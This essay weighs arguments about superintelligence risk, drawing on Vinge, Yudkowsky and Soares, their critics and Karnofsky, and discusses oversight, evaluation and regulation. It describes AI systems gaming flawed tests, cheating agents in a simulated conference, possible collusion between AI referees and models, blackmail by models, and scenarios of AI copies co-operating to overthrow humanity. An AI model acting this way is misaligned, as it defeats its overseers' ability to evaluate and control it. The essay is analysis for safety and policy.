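Vernor Vinge came across the problem of prediction as a novelist. In a passage quoted by Arbital, he recalls proposing a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers can't extrapolate past the arrival of minds greater than their own. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

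The reasoning is easiest to follow in chess. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. A weaker player therefore can't foresee everything a stronger one will do. But the weaker player can still expect to lose. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point about the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

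Arbital uses chess to show that you can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. You would give the same probabilities for an opponent that picks among the 20 at random, but you would expect to beat that opponent and lose to Deep Blue. A strange move by the random player is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed.

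Vinge's point applies to any large enough difference in skill, including one between two people. Thinking in a strange way doesn't guarantee an advantage either. According to Arbital, an AI might be unpredictable because it searches among strategies that people find hard to think about, yet still be less competent than people overall.

The chess comparison also depends on knowing what the player wants. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. A passenger who didn't know the destination could predict very little. We can infer from Vinge's point that a much more capable agent will probably get what it wants, but not that it will want something fatal to us.

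Chess also gives both sides equal forces. A program with only its king left can't beat anyone, however well it plays, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Kraus likewise objects that intelligence is not the same as power. How much a superintelligence could do would depend partly on the resources it started with and how long its experiments took.

### Can anyone test this?

Abilities that nobody can conceive of do not, alone, give any more reason to think a machine would be dangerous than to think it would be safe. One can always say that such a machine would defeat any proposed safeguard by some unknown method, but one can equally say that it would find an unknown way to keep everyone safe.

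Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They compare the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. They argue that a theory about how training produces goals should make testable predictions about today's models, though they don't demand evidence from an actual superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendly behaviour shows little about its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

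A fictional example in the book shows how hard it is to agree on a test of its theory. The story begins when an AI called Sable has finished training and can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and no catastrophe has followed. The story is only an illustration, so this doesn't refute the book, but it is unclear what an AI at that level would have to do, or fail to do, to count against the theory.

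*Belief in Intelligence* answers part of the objection well. Yudkowsky can't tell from individual moves whether Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. But he can still use his belief that Kasparov is better to predict who will win, and a series of losses would prove that belief wrong. So someone can have evidence about an outcome without knowing how it will be achieved.

The evidence for Kasparov's strength is a long record of games. Humanity has no record of contests with superintelligences, so researchers have to combine evidence from narrower ones, such as board games or finding flaws in software. These can show that machines are overtaking people in more and more fields, but not that a machine would win a conflict involving every field at once, and they provide little evidence about whether it would start one. The possibility that a superintelligence might do something we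 haven't thought of is a good reason to leave a margin of safety, but not to be certain that every margin will fail.

### Human-level minds in huge numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe even if no individual system were superintelligent. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using one estimate of both amounts, he calculates that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

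That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work without breaks, all 168 hours of the week. At human speed, 300 million of them would then work as many hours as 1.26 billion people with 40-hour jobs. At ten times human speed, they would do the work of 12.6 billion such people, more than are alive today.

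Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to grow up. Similarly, Vinge's prisoner, whose jailers think very slowly, could escape using only ideas that the jailers could have had themselves.

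We can't tell from the numbers alone who would win. Karnofsky's estimate depends on uncertain costs, and people would own the hardware that the copies ran on, at least at first. The copies may also make the same mistakes, which would make a large team less capable than we would expect from its size.

The argument also depends heavily on co-operation, because a population of AI systems, unlike a single superintelligence, would have to agree on a hostile goal. Karnofsky openly assumes that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. When others object that rival companies and governments would have AI systems of their own, he answers that this wouldn't help if all the systems sided with each other against people. Kraus thinks billions of capable AI agents might instead stop any one agent from taking over, even if their alignment (how well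 their goals match what people intend) is imperfect.

### Where would hostile goals come from?

Both arguments depend on AI systems pursuing their own goals over a long period, even when people object, and on those goals conflicting with human control or survival. Higher intelligence doesn't guarantee any of this, whether it differs from ours in kind or in degree.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such goals to come from training. They say training a mind to succeed also trains it "to want", in the sense that a chess program wants to win. Developers can't choose exactly what it will want, because they reward behaviour and don't write the goals themselves. Evolution, for example, favoured people who liked the taste of energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners with no energy. A powerful AI might develop similarly odd preferences and harm people without malice, much as people destroy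 the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution acts on genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts all the numbers in the network that produces the behaviour, so they compare it to raising a child. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. They also argue that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of "alien drives", such as blackmail and cheating, is typically human.

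If they are right, AI goals may be easier to understand than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but not necessarily safer, since the conquistadors did great harm with entirely human motives. It is more reassuring that bad behaviour is rare and that developers have reduced it by testing and correcting successive models. How reassuring this is depends on whether the same methods will keep working as AI systems become more powerful.

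Some dangers don't require AI to have hostile goals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI among the problems that rapid progress could bring. A ruler could misuse an obedient system, which would only need to be capable enough to do what the ruler wanted.

### One try or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will have only one chance to get a superintelligence's goals right. Developers can study an AI and learn from their mistakes while it is too weak to kill everyone, but after that, one mistake would be fatal. They argue that methods that worked on the weaker systems might fail on the stronger one, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth might fail near Mars.

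Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp break. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which some resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them.

A difference in kind would strongly support the idea of a single try. If a system began to think with concepts that weaker systems lacked, tests on the weaker ones would be a poor guide to what it would do. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden advance of this sort, like the one that took humans beyond chimpanzees, and considers such an advance far from certain.

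But a sharp break could also come from the number of AI systems alone. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of revolution, which can go quickly from peace to fighting when people see a chance to win together, even if their abilities haven't changed. So even though gradual progress gives developers more chances to find and correct problems, the danger could still appear suddenly.

### Judging work that people could not have done

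People don't need to be able to do a piece of work to tell whether it is good. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was quick to check because people had already settled what it had to prove and what counts as a valid step.

In most fields, checking is harder. A clinical trial can show whether an AI-designed drug works, but may take years. Other tasks have no agreed test. If an AI recommends a new constitution or a plan for governing later AI systems, people may disagree about what a good result would be. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans can't tell good proposals for aligning AI from bad ones. Kraus calls this a bold claim, and thinks near-future AI may be both safe enough to work with and able to produce useful ideas.

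Much depends on whether people can recognise a mistake when they see one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI writes far more reports than anyone can read, 1% of them contain a serious flaw, and reviewers pick reports at random.

| Chance of recognising a flaw in a report they read | Chance of finding no flaw in 100 reports | Reports needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
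| 100% | 37% | 299 |
| 50% | 61% | 598 |
| 10% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

The first three rows describe gaps in practice. Speed and numbers make the reviewers' job harder, but more reviewers or better tools would help. A gap in principle could leave reviewers in the situation described in the last row, where reading more reports wouldn't help. They would then have to judge the work by its results, which may come too late if the work is an irreversible decision.

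### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues describe a wider version of this difficulty, which they call the evaluation problem. Developers improve AI by scoring what it does, so they need tests that are quick, frequent and broad enough to measure general ability. Once AI exceeds human ability, developers can no longer compare its answers with human ones, and people can't mark the answers fast enough. A system under strong pressure to score well may also learn to pass a flawed test without doing what its designers wanted.

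Genewein and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. Developers could automate how tests are made, for example by having AI systems compete against each other. Chess programs can still be ranked this way, though no person can beat them. But winning a contest shows only that one system is better than another at that contest, not that either is safe. Developers could also measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but useful results are rare, so feedback is slow and noisy.

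AI might help to supervise AI. Paglieri and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026, in the simulated mathematics conference where some agents began to cheat and others warned against it. They think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheaters or alert the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that AI referees would have to resist persuasion and not collude with the systems they judged. The agents at the conference were judging their peers on a task with a clear rule, so the study is encouraging evidence about supervision among equals, but it doesn't measure how well a supervisor would do as the system it watches becomes more capable.

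The evaluation problem could also slow the arrival of superintelligence. Developers can't easily improve a system if they can't tell whether a new version is better than the last one, and an AI trying to improve itself would have the same problem.

### What should a law measure?

The belief that people will get only one try leads to the strictest policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Vinge doubted that bans could work, because better AI offers such great advantages that a country forbidding it would only ensure that others got it first. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, and a treaty is an attempt to address it.

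People who expect many tries usually prefer to test each generation of AI and correct it before building the next. The measures Genewein and colleagues list would suit this approach. They include licences for models above a certain level of computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reports. A regulator can apply these without knowing whether a system thinks as people do.

If the danger comes from speed and numbers, a test-score threshold for each model could miss it. A human-level system would get the same score whether a company ran ten copies or 300 million. The law would also have to consider how many copies were running, how fast they worked and what they controlled. The Sanders and Casar bill's provision on systems capable of disempowering humanity could in principle cover a group of copies, but the regulator would need a way to assess what they could do together.

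If superintelligence is likely to differ in kind, that would be a reason to set the threshold lower, so that it applies while people can still judge the test results, and to watch how systems reason as well as what they achieve. In the story of Sable, the AI starts thinking in a language its developers can't yet understand, and they carry on. Kraus thinks more cautious researchers would treat this as a warning sign. A law could require developers to pause at that point, even if the system's scores had not changed.
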